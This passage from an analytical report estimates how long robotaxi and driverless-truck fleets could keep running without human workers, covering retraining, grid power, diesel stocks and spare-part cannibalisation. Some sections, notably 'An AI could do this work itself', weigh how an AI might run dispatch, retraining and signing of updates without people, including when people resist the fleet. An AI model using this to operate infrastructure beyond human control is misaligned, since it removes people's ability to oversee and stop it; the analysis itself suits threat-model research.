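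The freeze lasted about three months. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), which cited unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By late October, Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

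Soon after the stoppage in Wuhan, Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that the service had resumed. Either this was wrong or the resumption was very brief, because customer service confirmed on 1 April that the service was suspended across the whole city. Residents began seeing the cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. By early August, people could book rides in three outlying districts, though FintecDaily found that users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car.

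The stoppage lasted a few hours, but passengers went without the service for about four months. For most of that time the dependence was of the legal kind, since the cars could presumably drive but Baidu kept them parked. Shuzhi Yanjiushe reported in July that most of them were still under covers in remote car parks.

China may also require operators to change the design. A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, would require a driving system's on-board software to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to Shuzhi Yanjiushe. This would rule out a car that sits in a traffic lane waiting for instructions. But a car that pulled over and parked whenever it lost its connection might still comply, so the standard could make stoppages safer without keeping fleets in service.

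### How a fleet learns from rare situations

In February 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove through a scene that police had closed off, according to Gioino (2026), in Fortune China's *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后*. A developer usually fixes such a fault by retraining the software, which means adjusting it with new examples. The car first has to record what happened, and it can't upload everything. Aslam and colleagues cite 426 gigabytes of data per kilometre for a Waymo car travelling at 24 km/h, or about 10 terabytes an hour. Uploading nine hours of this data over a 50-megabit connection would take more than five months.

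The car therefore has to select the useful moments. In the German design, the vehicle saves its sensor data when its perception models disagree or when it detects an unfamiliar object. It might save data from the police scene if the models disagreed about the tape across the road, but it might not if every model detected the tape and the car drove on anyway. For a mistake like that, the developer would need another trigger, such as a complaint from the police.

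People or software then label the tape, the officers and the closed part of the road in the recording. Somebody also has to decide what the car should have done. The developer trains a new version of the software on this and many similar scenes, together with ordinary driving so that it doesn't get worse at everything else.

Before releasing the new version, the developer tests it in simulation on old and new recordings. The new version should stop for police tape but not for a string of flags above a car dealership. Test drivers may then take it onto real roads. A cautious company would send it to a few cars first, because a bad release, like a failed server, could stop the whole fleet.

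Retraining can't fix everything. Gioino reports that Waymo's cars couldn't close their own doors, so the company hired delivery couriers to shut doors passengers had left open.

### How quickly a frozen version would age

If retraining ended, the fleet would keep its last software version, with any faults in it. The headline and summary of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) suggest that this would soon cause trouble. According to the summary, Waymo's cars kept meeting unexpected situations that they had no script for.

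But these faults appeared while Waymo was expanding, so they don't show how fast software becomes outdated. A larger fleet driving in more places will have more faults even if the rate per mile is falling. A fleet that no longer received updates could stay in the cities where its software already worked.

Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones are also weak evidence of ageing, because all of these existed long before Waymo did. An older version would presumably have had many of the same faults, but those faults wouldn't have worsened with time.

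Software becomes less useful when the world changes. Manufacturers bring out new vehicles, cities introduce new signals, and legislators change traffic rules. Even a replacement camera can cause trouble if its pictures look different from those in the training data.

Suppose a frozen version of the software gets stuck once every 1,000 miles, and each year of changes makes it get stuck one more time every 5,000 miles. After five years, the cars would get stuck once every 500 miles. The fleet would be less useful but would still work. An operator could measure the real yearly increase by running last year's software on this year's recordings, if the simulation were good enough to show where the old version would have got stuck.

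In a world with far fewer people, the usual changes would mostly stop. There would be no new car models, hardly any school buses and no police scenes. But tall grass might grow through the joints in the pavement, and deer might sleep on the warm surface at night. Software trained on busy, well-kept streets might treat the grass as a solid obstacle and stop. The simpler lidar method could make the same mistake, because it would find a cluster of points where the grass was. A fleet might therefore need a lot of retraining in the first few years and very little afterwards.

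Freezing the software would be most harmful if people were resisting the fleet. If they discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet made a car stop, the trick would work on every car until somebody changed the software. They could also try new tricks every day.

### An AI could do this work itself

Most of the people who run these outside services work at computers. An AI able to plan how to move chips and fuel could probably also assign trucks, renew certificates, label recordings and train new driving software. If it controlled the data centres, these services would continue without human staff until the power, cooling or hardware failed.

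To update a well-designed vehicle, the AI would need access to the servers and a way to sign the new software with the developer's secret digital key, because the vehicle rejects software without that signature. If people kept the key in a device that the AI couldn't reach, the AI could run the existing version but not install a better one. A company that had already let an AI release software by itself would have removed this obstacle.

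Hardware failures would probably stop retraining before they stopped dispatch. If 5% of a data centre's servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. Dispatch needs very few of them. One or two ordinary servers could probably handle the messages from 4,000 trucks each reporting its position once a second. Training a large model takes many chips working together for days or weeks, so failures would disrupt it sooner, though a fleet could operate with less frequent retraining.

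Cooling could fail much earlier than the servers do. When one server breaks, the others keep running, but if a pump fails and there is no spare, a whole room of machines may overheat and shut down within minutes. The AI could protect dispatch by moving it to a small computer at each depot, or even to the trucks. If the AI itself needed a data centre full of chips to run, it couldn't move as easily, and it would have to keep the power and cooling on even if it had no trucks.

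## Electricity and fuel

Waymo's robotaxis run on batteries, while Aurora's and Kodiak's driverless trucks burn diesel. People operate and repair the equipment that supplies both electricity and diesel. The table lists where people work in each supply chain. The times are rough estimates, and each assumes that only the people in that row stop working.

| Fleet | Step | What people do | How long the fleet lasts without them |
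|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Plugging in | Connect and disconnect the cable | About a day |
| Electric cars | Depot chargers | Replace worn cables and faulty parts | Years, with fewer chargers each year |
| Electric cars | Lines and transformers | Repair damage, cut back trees | Months at a typical depot |
| Electric cars | Grid control | Schedule plants, respond to faults | A day to perhaps two weeks |
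| Electric cars | Power plants | Maintain, restart after a fault | Days to months, depending on the type |
| Diesel trucks | Filling the tank | Connect the nozzle | Up to six days |
| Diesel trucks | Depot pump | Repair it, restore its power | Up to six days after it fails |
| Diesel trucks | Tanker delivery | Drive, connect the hoses | About two weeks |
| Diesel trucks | Pipeline and refinery | Run the controls, maintain the plant | About a month, if everyone keeps buying diesel |

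### Plugging in

The electric Jaguar that Waymo has used for most of its fleet has an official range of around 240 miles. The cars drive about 190 miles a day, so nearly all of them have to charge daily. Depot staff plug them in. If all the staff left, most of the cars would be out of charge within about a day.

Machines can already recharge a car without human help. A robot arm can find the charging port with a camera and push the plug in. Wireless charging uses an alternating current in a coil on the ground to create a magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil under the car. At 11 kilowatts, a robotaxi would need about six hours to replace the roughly 60 kilowatt-hours it uses in a day. Tesla presented wireless charging as part of its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, when it unveiled the car in 2024. In China, the carmaker Nio runs stations that swap an empty battery for a full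 one in a few minutes.

Large robotaxi fleets still seem to rely mostly on people to plug in the cars, probably because the labour is cheap. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars charges once a day and each charge takes a minute of somebody's time, the work adds up to 67 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that costs about $730,000 a year, or $180 per car. Putting a robot at every charger is unlikely to cost less, particularly since somebody has to be at the depot anyway to clean the cabins.

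So this is a need of the budget, and one that an operator could remove with some years of notice.

### The flat batteries of 4 July 2026

A car's battery can also run out when its depot is working normally. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and afterwards traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge barely moved. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. One witness saw about 20 get stuck, while Waymo's statement mentioned "several".

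None of these numbers is a count of flat batteries. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports only that "a number of Waymos" needed a tow after losing power. World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論* reports that Waymo acknowledged some cars had lost power. Others may have stopped for different reasons. Many people in the area lost cellular service that night, and Koopman told ABC7 that lost connections and a shortage of remote assistants can both leave cars stuck.

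World Journal attributes the flat batteries to long idling, but the cars that ran out of power had probably also entered the jam with little charge left, perhaps after a busy evening. The Jaguar's battery holds about 85 usable kilowatt-hours. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, which is a guess, a full battery would last 28 hours in a jam, and one at 10% would last less than three.

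If that is right, Waymo could fix the problem fairly simply by keeping any car with less than, say, 30% charge away from large events. The cars that did go could then last over eight hours in a jam, but fewer would be available on the busiest night of the summer.

Recovering the cars was much harder. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff and the local authorities, mainly the fire department, needed several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. City officials said the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

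Robotaxis also held each other up, as they had in the December blackout. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at one junction with a line of other robotaxis waiting behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly worked out that the line wasn't moving and overtook it one car at a time.

Mayor Lurie later wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Flat batteries could be part of the reason, since nobody can drive a car with no power, but he may have been complaining about other cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie also wanted companies to show they can handle such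 a night before the state lets them operate. In October the city kept robotaxis out of the northern waterfront during Fleet Week, from 10 AM to 6 PM on three days.

For a fleet without human help, towing matters more than batteries. The fleet could keep running if it lost a few cars to bad luck every week, but a car with a dead battery in a narrow street blocks the street until a tow truck arrives.

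### How long a grid runs without staff

A depot with robotic chargers would still need the grid. Generators have to supply as much power as customers use at every moment. If they supply too little, they slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds. People in control rooms do the slower work, such as scheduling power plants for the evening peak and rerouting power after a line fails so that another failure doesn't overload the remaining lines.

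The blackout of 14 August 2003 gives some idea of what happens when grid operators don't respond to faults. Alarm software failed at an Ohio utility shortly after 2 PM, so its operators didn't realise they were losing lines, several of which had sagged into trees. About two hours later the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people lost power. Heavy demand that summer afternoon made the grid less able to absorb failures. But the neighbouring control rooms had staff, and a grid with no staff anywhere would have had less protection.

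On a mild day with few faults, an unattended grid might run for much longer. A reasonable guess is from a few hours to a week or two, depending mainly on the weather. The power plants would fail at different times. The table gives rough guesses for these times, assuming the grid is still working.

| Plant | What would stop it | Time without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | A fault that shuts the turbine down, or a loss of pipeline pressure | Days to weeks |
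| Nuclear | An automatic safety shutdown | Days to weeks |
| Hydro | Debris on the intake screens, worn bearings, a stuck gate | Weeks to months |
| Solar | Failed inverters, dirt, plants growing over the panels | Years |

A gas-fired power plant gets its fuel by pipeline rather than by road, but some of the compressors that move the gas run on electricity. In February 2021, power cuts in Texas shut down gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the electricity shortage worse. Grid operators cut off millions of customers to prevent a complete collapse of the grid.

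A nuclear reactor's core holds enough fuel for 18 months or more. American regulations require licensed operators in the control room at all times, but the reactor might run without them until a sensor or pump failed and its safety systems shut it down. If the grid collapsed, the reactor would normally shut down much sooner, because it would have nowhere to send its power.

Many hydro plants already run with nobody on site, controlled from an office that may be hundreds of miles away. They can also restart without power from outside, which most large plants can't. A region with plenty of hydro, such as Washington State, might therefore keep some electricity for far longer than Texas. That would happen only if a person or software disconnected the dams and nearby customers from the failing grid in time.

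Electricity supply would also depend on how people stopped cooperating. If they stopped working but stayed at home, they would keep using electricity, and demand would still peak in the evening. If everyone died, demand would fall, leaving much more spare capacity, but the fall could cause trouble because too much power is as bad for the grid as too little.

An AI could probably take over the control rooms, since most of that work happens on computers, but it couldn't cut back the trees near power lines. The average American customer loses power a little more than once a year, and crews usually restore it within hours. If each depot lost power at random, once a year on average, and nobody repaired anything, half of the depots would be without power after about eight months, even if every power plant ran perfectly.

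Large transformers would be the hardest parts to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, manufacturers build many of them to order, and delivery can take years. To keep a large grid running, an AI would need the factories that make transformers as well as repair crews.

### Solar panels and batteries cut off from the grid

A depot could avoid most of these problems by making its own electricity and operating as an "island", the engineering term for a small network that runs separately from the main grid.

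Suppose a depot in Phoenix charges 50 robotaxis that each use 63 kilowatt-hours a day. A kilowatt of solar panels there produces about 5 kilowatt-hours a day, averaged over the year, so the depot would need around 630 kilowatts of panels. The panels would cover three or four acres. The depot would also need batteries for charging at night, unless the cars charged around midday. In a cloudier city it might need twice as many panels.

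A depot powered by its own solar panels would need no fuel deliveries and have no long power lines to repair. Its weakest parts would probably be the inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current most equipment uses. Inverters typically last 10 to 15 years. If the depot had 20 small ones and lost one a year, half would still work after a decade. A single large inverter would be cheaper, but one fault could stop the whole depot.

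How long an electric fleet could keep charging without people depends heavily on its design. Charging would fail after about a day if the fleet relies on people to plug in the cars, after a few days or weeks if robotic chargers draw on the public grid, and after perhaps ten years if they draw on an isolated power system. By then the cars would probably have worn out.

The same approach could power heavy trucks. An electric truck uses roughly 2 kilowatt-hours a mile, so 10,000 trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would need about 1.1 million kilowatts of panels, less than 1% of the solar capacity the United States already has. But the fleet couldn't rely on a typical solar farm if the grid failed, because most inverters follow the grid's voltage and frequency and switch off without it, partly to avoid electrocuting people repairing the lines. To run without the grid, a solar farm needs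 at least one inverter that can set the voltage and frequency by itself, normally backed by a battery. Either people would have to install this equipment before the grid failed, or machines would have to install it afterwards.

### From the refinery to the truck

Diesel suits the long highway routes that Aurora has chosen. A truck carrying 250 gallons can travel about 1,600 miles at 6.5 miles per gallon, enough to go from Fort Worth to Phoenix and more than halfway back. With no driver on board, staff at the terminals fill the tanks.

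If refuelling stopped, the trucks could run only until their tanks were empty. A truck that covers 100,000 miles a year averages 274 miles a day, so a full tank would last six days. A driverless truck can drive almost without stopping, and one that did would empty its tank in less than a day and a half.

Refueling a truck is fairly easy to automate, because the operator can choose the fuel cap and park every truck in exactly the same place. Companies have tested robot arms that refuel cars and mining vehicles. Ordinary truck stops don't have them, presumably for the same reason that depots still use people to plug in cars.

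The next limit is the depot's own tank. A depot with 30,000 gallons for 50 trucks that each burn 42 gallons a day would run out of fuel in 14 days, or in four if each truck drove 1,000 miles a day.

A tanker normally refills the depot long before that. Its driver identifies himself to the computer at a distribution terminal, connects a loading arm to collect the diesel, drives to the depot and connects another hose. An automated driving system could do the driving, but the terminal's pump would stay locked without someone to do the driver's other tasks there. The diesel reaches the terminal from a refinery through a pipeline, whose operators open valves and start pumps from a distant control room.

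Refineries need staff around the clock and a steady power supply. Without staff, a refinery would probably shut down within days, or within seconds if the power failed. Restarting it takes a large crew and often more than a week. Once the refineries stop, the fleet can run only on diesel that has already been produced.

### Enough diesel for 29 years

EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026) reports that American stocks of distillate, the group of fuels that includes diesel, stood at 106.8 million barrels on 27 November 2026. The country was using about 3.8 million barrels a day, according to Terminal's *Запаси нафти у США зросли на 3,3 млн барелів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of US government data. If production and trade had stopped that day and use had continued at that rate, the stocks would have lasted about 28 days.

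Stocks had fallen to 99.3 million barrels on 30 October that year, the lowest level since May 2003, according to Terminal's *Запаси бензину в США скоротилися до 209 млн барелів* (2026).

A driverless fleet would need very little of this fuel. A truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at 6.5 miles per gallon burns about 15,400 gallons, or 366 barrels of 42 gallons each. A fleet of 10,000 such trucks, 50 times as many as Aurora expected to have at the end of 2026, would burn about 3.7 million barrels a year. The country burns slightly more than that in a day. If nobody else used any, the November stocks would supply the 10,000 trucks for 29 years.

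The figure needs correcting because distillate includes heating oil as well as the diesel for trucks, trains and farm machinery, according to Xinhua's *U.S. distillate fuel oil inventories fall as prices surge* (2026). Some of it is also at the bottom of tanks or in pipelines, where it is hard to pump out. But EIA's *Weekly Petroleum Status Report* (2026), the source of the government data, leaves out several emergency reserves in the Northeast. Even if the trucks could use only half of the stocks, they would have enough for more than 14 years.

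The fuel would spoil long before then. Diesel slowly reacts with oxygen and forms gums. Water also condenses in the tank, and microbes grow where it meets the fuel. The resulting sludge blocks the truck's filters. Untreated diesel usually keeps for about a year, but it can keep for several with additives, a cool dry tank and regular filtering. If it lasted one year, 10,000 trucks would use less than 4% of the stocks before the rest went bad. It would take about 290,000 trucks to use all of the fuel in that time.

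Crude oil keeps much better. The government's emergency stockpile, which held 270.5 million barrels in late November according to EconoTimes, can stay in its underground salt caverns for decades. But trucks can't burn crude, and the refineries that could turn it into diesel need staff.

Pumps would cause trouble even earlier. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many filling stations around New York had fuel in their tanks but no electricity to pump it. The diesel supply would therefore fail soon after the grid, unless the depot had its own power. A generator that burns a gallon an hour could easily run a pump delivering 20 gallons a minute, so the depot would need only a tiny share of its diesel to pump the rest.

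The fleet also needs access to the fuel. A large storage tank might hold 100,000 barrels, which would supply Aurora's 200 trucks for 16 months, but somebody would have to open the valves, and the terminal's computers would have to accept the order. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the East Coast, shut its main pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business computers. The pipeline was undamaged, but filling stations across the Southeast ran out of petrol.

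Modern diesel trucks also need diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water that cleans the exhaust. A truck uses about one gallon of it for every 40 gallons of diesel. The engine could run without the fluid, but to satisfy pollution rules, manufacturers have programmed their trucks to slow down when it runs out, in some cases to walking pace. Because the limit is in the software, it would remain even if the rules and the regulator disappeared. An operator would have to remove the limit or store about 385 gallons of fluid per truck for each year of operation, and the fluid spoils after a year or two.

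As fleets work today, the diesel supply chain would fail within six days. Robotic nozzles would keep it going for about two weeks, until the depots ran dry. It could last a year or so if the fleet also had driverless tankers, machines to connect their hoses, control of a few storage terminals and generators for the pumps. Careful treatment of the fuel could extend that to perhaps three or four years. After that, the fleet would need a working refinery or electric trucks.

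All of this assumes nobody else wants the diesel. If people stopped working for the fleet but were still alive, they would need it for tractors, generators and heating. They could empty the national stocks in about a month at the normal rate of use, and probably faster once they heard the refineries had closed.

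## Vehicles, sensors and spare parts

Few robotaxis would last ten years without spare parts, though a depot with its own solar panels might be able to charge them for that long. A Waymo car drives about 190 miles a day, or 69,000 miles a year, which is roughly five times as far as an ordinary American car, so parts that last a private owner several years can wear out in months.

### What wears out, and how soon

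Tyres wear out first. Business Motoring's *EV tyres cost fleets more, require replacement earlier, epyx finds* reports that in August 2025, the average electric car needed its first tyre change at 14,352 miles, compared with 18,333 for petrol and diesel cars. The figures come from epyx, a British platform that fleets use to manage servicing. A Waymo car drives 14,352 miles in 11 weeks.

Electric cars need less of most other kinds of work because they have no engine oil, spark plugs or timing belt. Gohlke (2021), in research for the US energy department, estimated that scheduled maintenance costs 6.1 cents a mile for an electric car and 10.1 cents for a petrol one.

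In the table below, the tyre figure comes from epyx and the lidar figures from a manufacturer. The other intervals are rough estimates.

| Part | Typical interval | If it fails on a human-driven car | If it fails on a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 14,000 miles | Stops | Stops |
| Brake pads | 50,000 miles or more | Unsafe to drive | Unsafe to drive |
| Cabin air filter | 15,000–30,000 miles | Stale air | Stale air |
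| Main battery | Several hundred thousand miles | Shorter range, eventually stops | The same |
| Lidar | 10,000–100,000 hours between failures | Most cars have none | Usually has to stop |
| Cameras | Several years | Driver looks out of the window | May have to stop |
| Sensor cleaner | Refill every few days or weeks | Driver wipes the windscreen | May stop in rain or dirt |
| Driving computer | Several years | Has none | Stops |

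LSLiDAR, a Chinese manufacturer, claims that its newer lidars average 100,000 hours between failures, ten times the figure for traditional mechanical ones. A car running four lidars for 16 hours a day would lose one about every four years at the newer rate, and more than two a year at the older one. Radar should be more durable. Motional points out that automotive radars have no moving parts and have been in ordinary cars for years.

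Waymo replaces lidars, other sensors, brakes and fluids at its own depots, according to Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026). The spinning lidar on each car's roof displays a coloured symbol so staff can see what kind of service the car needs.

A failed sensor doesn't always have to stop the car. Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, and it could probably drive fairly well with 12 cameras. The operator decides how much risk to accept, and could accept much more on roads with no people. The driving computer is harder to do without. Continental, the German parts maker, is developing a fallback system for Aurora's trucks that takes over if the main one fails, but it only drives the truck to a safe place, where the truck waits for a new part.

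Developers make bold claims about how long their hardware will last. TechNode (2025) reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, expects its components to last ten years and 600,000 kilometres. At Waymo's daily mileage, a car would reach that distance in less than five and a half years. Aurora says its new truck hardware will last a million miles, or ten years at 100,000 miles a year. But Aurora's whole fleet had driven only about 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to IMPO's *Roush to Manufacture 1,000 Aurora Driverless Trucks a Year*. Driverless service therefore can't have confirmed Aurora's claim yet, though laboratory tests and supervised driving can provide some evidence for it.

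Trucks that drive more hours a day also wear out sooner. Pony.ai designed its latest truck system for 20,000 hours and up to a million kilometres, according to *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025). A truck driving 20 hours a day at 80 km/h would cover a million kilometres in under two years.

### Where a driving computer and a lidar come from

Pony.ai's robotaxis use four of Nvidia's Orin chips. Nvidia designs Orin in California, and Samsung makes it in South Korea, on silicon wafers from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu in Japan. Samsung prints the circuits with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, whose lenses come from Zeiss in Germany.

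The chips then go on a circuit board, which needs memory from a company such as Micron and hundreds of capacitors, tiny parts that smooth the electric current, from a company such as Murata in Japan. The board also needs simple transistors and diodes. Nexperia, a Dutch company, has long made many of these in Hamburg and sent them to Guangdong in China for assembly, but its European arm had suspended those shipments by early 2026, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. The supply chain so far includes nine firms in six countries, counting Pony.ai but not the firms that supply the chemicals, copper and glass cloth inside the board.

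A driverless fleet can run into trouble with its vehicles, sensors or spare parts. In Levin's *The AI Boom Is Making Ordinary Car Parts Harder To Get*, the chief executive of the electric carmaker Rivian says that building a car takes thousands of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. Rivian's hardware chief adds that demand from data centres has made the glass for circuit boards "really hard to find". The company now also has to plan for capacitors, which it used to take for granted.

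Waymo doesn't publish a parts list for its lidar, but a typical spinning lidar needs lasers, light detectors, lenses, a processing chip and a small motor. The lasers often contain gallium, and China produces nearly all of the world's supply. The motor's magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and sometimes a little dysprosium to help them withstand heat. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets that contain them.

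The car itself can also be imported. Soha's *Chịu thuế 102%, một công ty 'anh em' với Google vẫn nhập*, a Vietnamese article based on a Forbes report, says that the Ojai's body, battery and motor come from a factory in Ningbo, China, and that Waymo adds the driving hardware in the United States. Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of these cars despite a 102.5% tariff.

### What happened when parts ran short

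A chip shortage reduced vehicle production by more than 10 million in 2021, according to S&P Global figures in Auto Dealer Today. Carmakers had cut their orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers couldn't expand quickly when demand came back. S&P Global (2026) explains that the shortage stopped production lines because nearly every vehicle uses the missing analog chips.

Two disputes in 2025 showed how quickly a shortage can arrive. In April, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed its Chicago plant for about a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan later that month.

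The second dispute started when the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Chinese-owned Nexperia. On 4 October, China restricted exports of the chips that Nexperia makes there, according to Just Auto. Honda stopped car production in Mexico before the end of the month. It also halved output at its plant in Ontario, according to Caixin Global (2025). Transport Topics reported that the European carmakers' association warned on 29 October that its members might have to stop production within days, although Mercedes said it had enough chips for the short term. The trouble continued into the new year, when Honda stopped work at plants in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*.

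Nexperia's chips often cost only a few cents each, and Caixin puts the company's share of the market for this type of automotive chip at 5%. Their absence still stopped a car factory in less than four weeks.

A third shortage, of memory chips, was a better test for driverless fleets because highly automated cars use more memory. Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year* (2026) reported in June that automotive memory prices had risen about 180% in three months. Chipmakers had moved most of their advanced capacity to memory for AI servers, and the car industry buys only about 3% of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory.

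But no driverless operator appears to have lost service because of it. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis in August, according to *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). In November it still expected to reach 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*. Waymo's fleet grew by about a third between February and October.

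Robotaxi companies can probably afford to outbid most other buyers. If a robotaxi contains $500 worth of memory, a 180% price rise would add $900 to the cost of the car, which is less than 1% of Soha's estimate of $103,000 for an Ojai. S&P Global (2026) expects carmakers to respond to a tighter shortage by building fewer cheap models, since expensive ones earn more from each chip. The episode does not show how driverless fleets would cope if there were no parts to buy.

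### Why a stopped factory needn't stop a fleet

A factory can't finish a car without every part, but a car already on the road needs only replacements for the parts that break. Most small chips of the kind Honda was missing will outlast the cars they are in. During the 2021 shortage, people kept their old cars longer, and the 10 million vehicles the industry didn't build amounted to less than 1% of those in use worldwide.

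Repairs can also continue after sales stop. The United States barred Polestar, a Chinese-owned carmaker, from selling its 2027 models but allowed it to service existing cars, according to *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (Fix, 2026). If a carmaker stops building cars while its suppliers keep working, it might have more parts for repairs.

These shocks could also make a parts shortage look less serious than it would be without people. They ended, or at least eased, because people found other suppliers, redesigned circuit boards and negotiated with governments. S&P Global (2025) describes distributors' stocks as a way to gain time for this work. Larger stocks also have limits, because memory chips for one vehicle system often don't fit another (Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S, 2025). If nobody looked for replacements, the fleet would have only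 the parts already in stock.

### A fleet that lives on its own parts

A fleet can take parts from its own broken vehicles, a practice mechanics call cannibalisation. Suppose 1,000 identical robotaxis receive no new sensors, computers or major parts. Each car needs four lidars, and each lidar has a 10% chance of failing in a year of use. The car also needs a driving computer (5% chance of failing), steering and brake electronics (4%), a battery (3%) and a motor (3%). These rates are guesses.

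Without repairs, a car runs only until its first failure. The chance that all eight parts survive a year is 0.9⁴ × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 56%.

With cannibalisation, a car that has lost its battery can give its lidars to four other cars. The fleet then shrinks only as fast as its supply of the least reliable part, in this case lidars:

Cars running after t years = 1,000 × 0.9ᵗ

The table also shows what happens if the operator starts with 950 spare lidars, or if lidars fail more often as they age.

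| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 563 | 178 | 57 |
| Cannibalisation | 900 | 729 | 590 |
| Cannibalisation and 950 spare lidars | 950 | 857 | 774 |
| Cannibalisation, with lidar failures rising from 10% in year 1 to 30% in year 5 | 900 | 612 | 321 |

Cannibalising broken cars for parts leaves ten times as many cars running after five years. Adding fewer than one spare lidar per car then keeps another 184 running before the driving computer becomes the limiting part. Spare batteries would not keep any more cars running until the operator had solved the shortages of lidars and computers.

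The result depends heavily on the lidar's failure rate. If all four lidars were as unreliable as LSLiDAR says traditional units are, and ran 16 hours a day, only about 54 cars would still be running after five years, even with perfect cannibalisation.

The model is also optimistic in several ways. It assumes that removing a part never damages it, that stored parts don't deteriorate and that repairs take no time, and it leaves out crashes. If 2% of the cars were destroyed beyond salvage each year, the 590 would fall to about 530. A real fleet may also have several types of car whose parts aren't interchangeable, as Waymo's does with its Jaguars and Ojais.

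Taking parts from broken cars hardly helps with tyres, because those cars' tyres are usually worn as well. The model assumes a separate store of tyres, brake pads and other consumables. If a car needed a full set of tyres every 14,352 miles, the fleet in the second row would use about 75,000 tyres in five years. Storing them would take a large warehouse, but rubber keeps reasonably well for that long in a cool, dark place.

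### Who changes the parts?

In the first year, the cannibalising fleet would need about 445 repairs to sensors, computers and other major parts, or nine a week. It would also need about 4,600 sets of tyres, or 13 a day. Tyre changes would be about ten times as frequent as the other repairs, and they are the job robots are closest to doing.

In May 2026, the American company Automated Tire introduced SmartBay, a robotic system that changes two tyres at a time without taking the wheels off the vehicle (Oitzman, 2026, *Automated Tire decloaks with new autonomous tire-changing SmartBay*). The company says SmartBay also balances wheels and inspects vehicles (Henderson, 2026, *SmartBay and RoboTire Put Tyre Fitting Automation in Focus*). *AI robot can change your tires in half the time* (Axios, 2026) attributes the demand for such machines partly to electric cars, which wear out tyres faster, and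 partly to a shortage of technicians.

A rival robot, PitPro, removes whole wheels and fits new ones from a carousel. Its founder says it can change all four in 15 minutes, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Tired of tire service?*. At that speed, one robot could handle the fleet's 13 cars a day in a little over three hours. But a technician still operates the lift and positions the jacks, and somebody has to put new tyres on the wheels and load the carousel.

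The other nine repairs a week are much more varied. Replacing a lidar means unplugging and removing the old unit, fitting the new one and checking its alignment. An error of one degree would make an object 100 metres away appear nearly two metres out of place, enough to make a car seem to be in the next lane. Software can do much of the alignment, and Aurora already groups its truck sensors in modular pods to make servicing easier. A robot could probably learn to swap a pod if every truck parked in the same position.

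Some faults are hard to trace. A camera that keeps cutting out may have a bad chip, a loose plug or a wire that has rubbed through behind a panel. No company appears to sell a robot that can find and repair such a fault on an ordinary vehicle. An AI could read the car's error codes and work out what to test, but a person or robot would still have to take off the panel.

A fleet could avoid some of these repairs by replacing large modules instead of small parts. If a wire broke inside a door, for example, a robot could replace the whole door. This would use up spares faster, because the fleet would discard a working window and motor along with each broken wire. The car's software might also reject a working computer from a scrapped car, because manufacturers often use digital keys to tie a computer to one vehicle, partly to deter thieves.

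At the end of 2026, people do nearly all of this work. Waymo has hired a company called Element to coordinate maintenance and look after charging, starting in San Diego, according to Electrek's *Waymo taps fleet giant Element to scale its robotaxi service*. One good mechanic could probably handle nine lidar or computer swaps a week, so a few helpers would matter a lot here too.

### Trucks that carry their own spares

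A driverless fleet that supplied itself would have to carry its own spare parts. If too many trucks broke down, fewer spares would arrive, and more trucks would break down.

Spare parts would take up little of a fleet's freight capacity. Suppose a truck drives 100,000 miles a year and uses 12 tyres that weigh 50 kilograms each, plus 400 kilograms of other parts, for a total of one tonne of spares. If it carries 20 tonnes on each of 100 trips, it moves 2,000 tonnes a year, so a fleet would use about 0.05% of its capacity to carry its own spares. The fleet could lose most of its trucks and still deliver the spares, provided that the roads were open and the parts existed.

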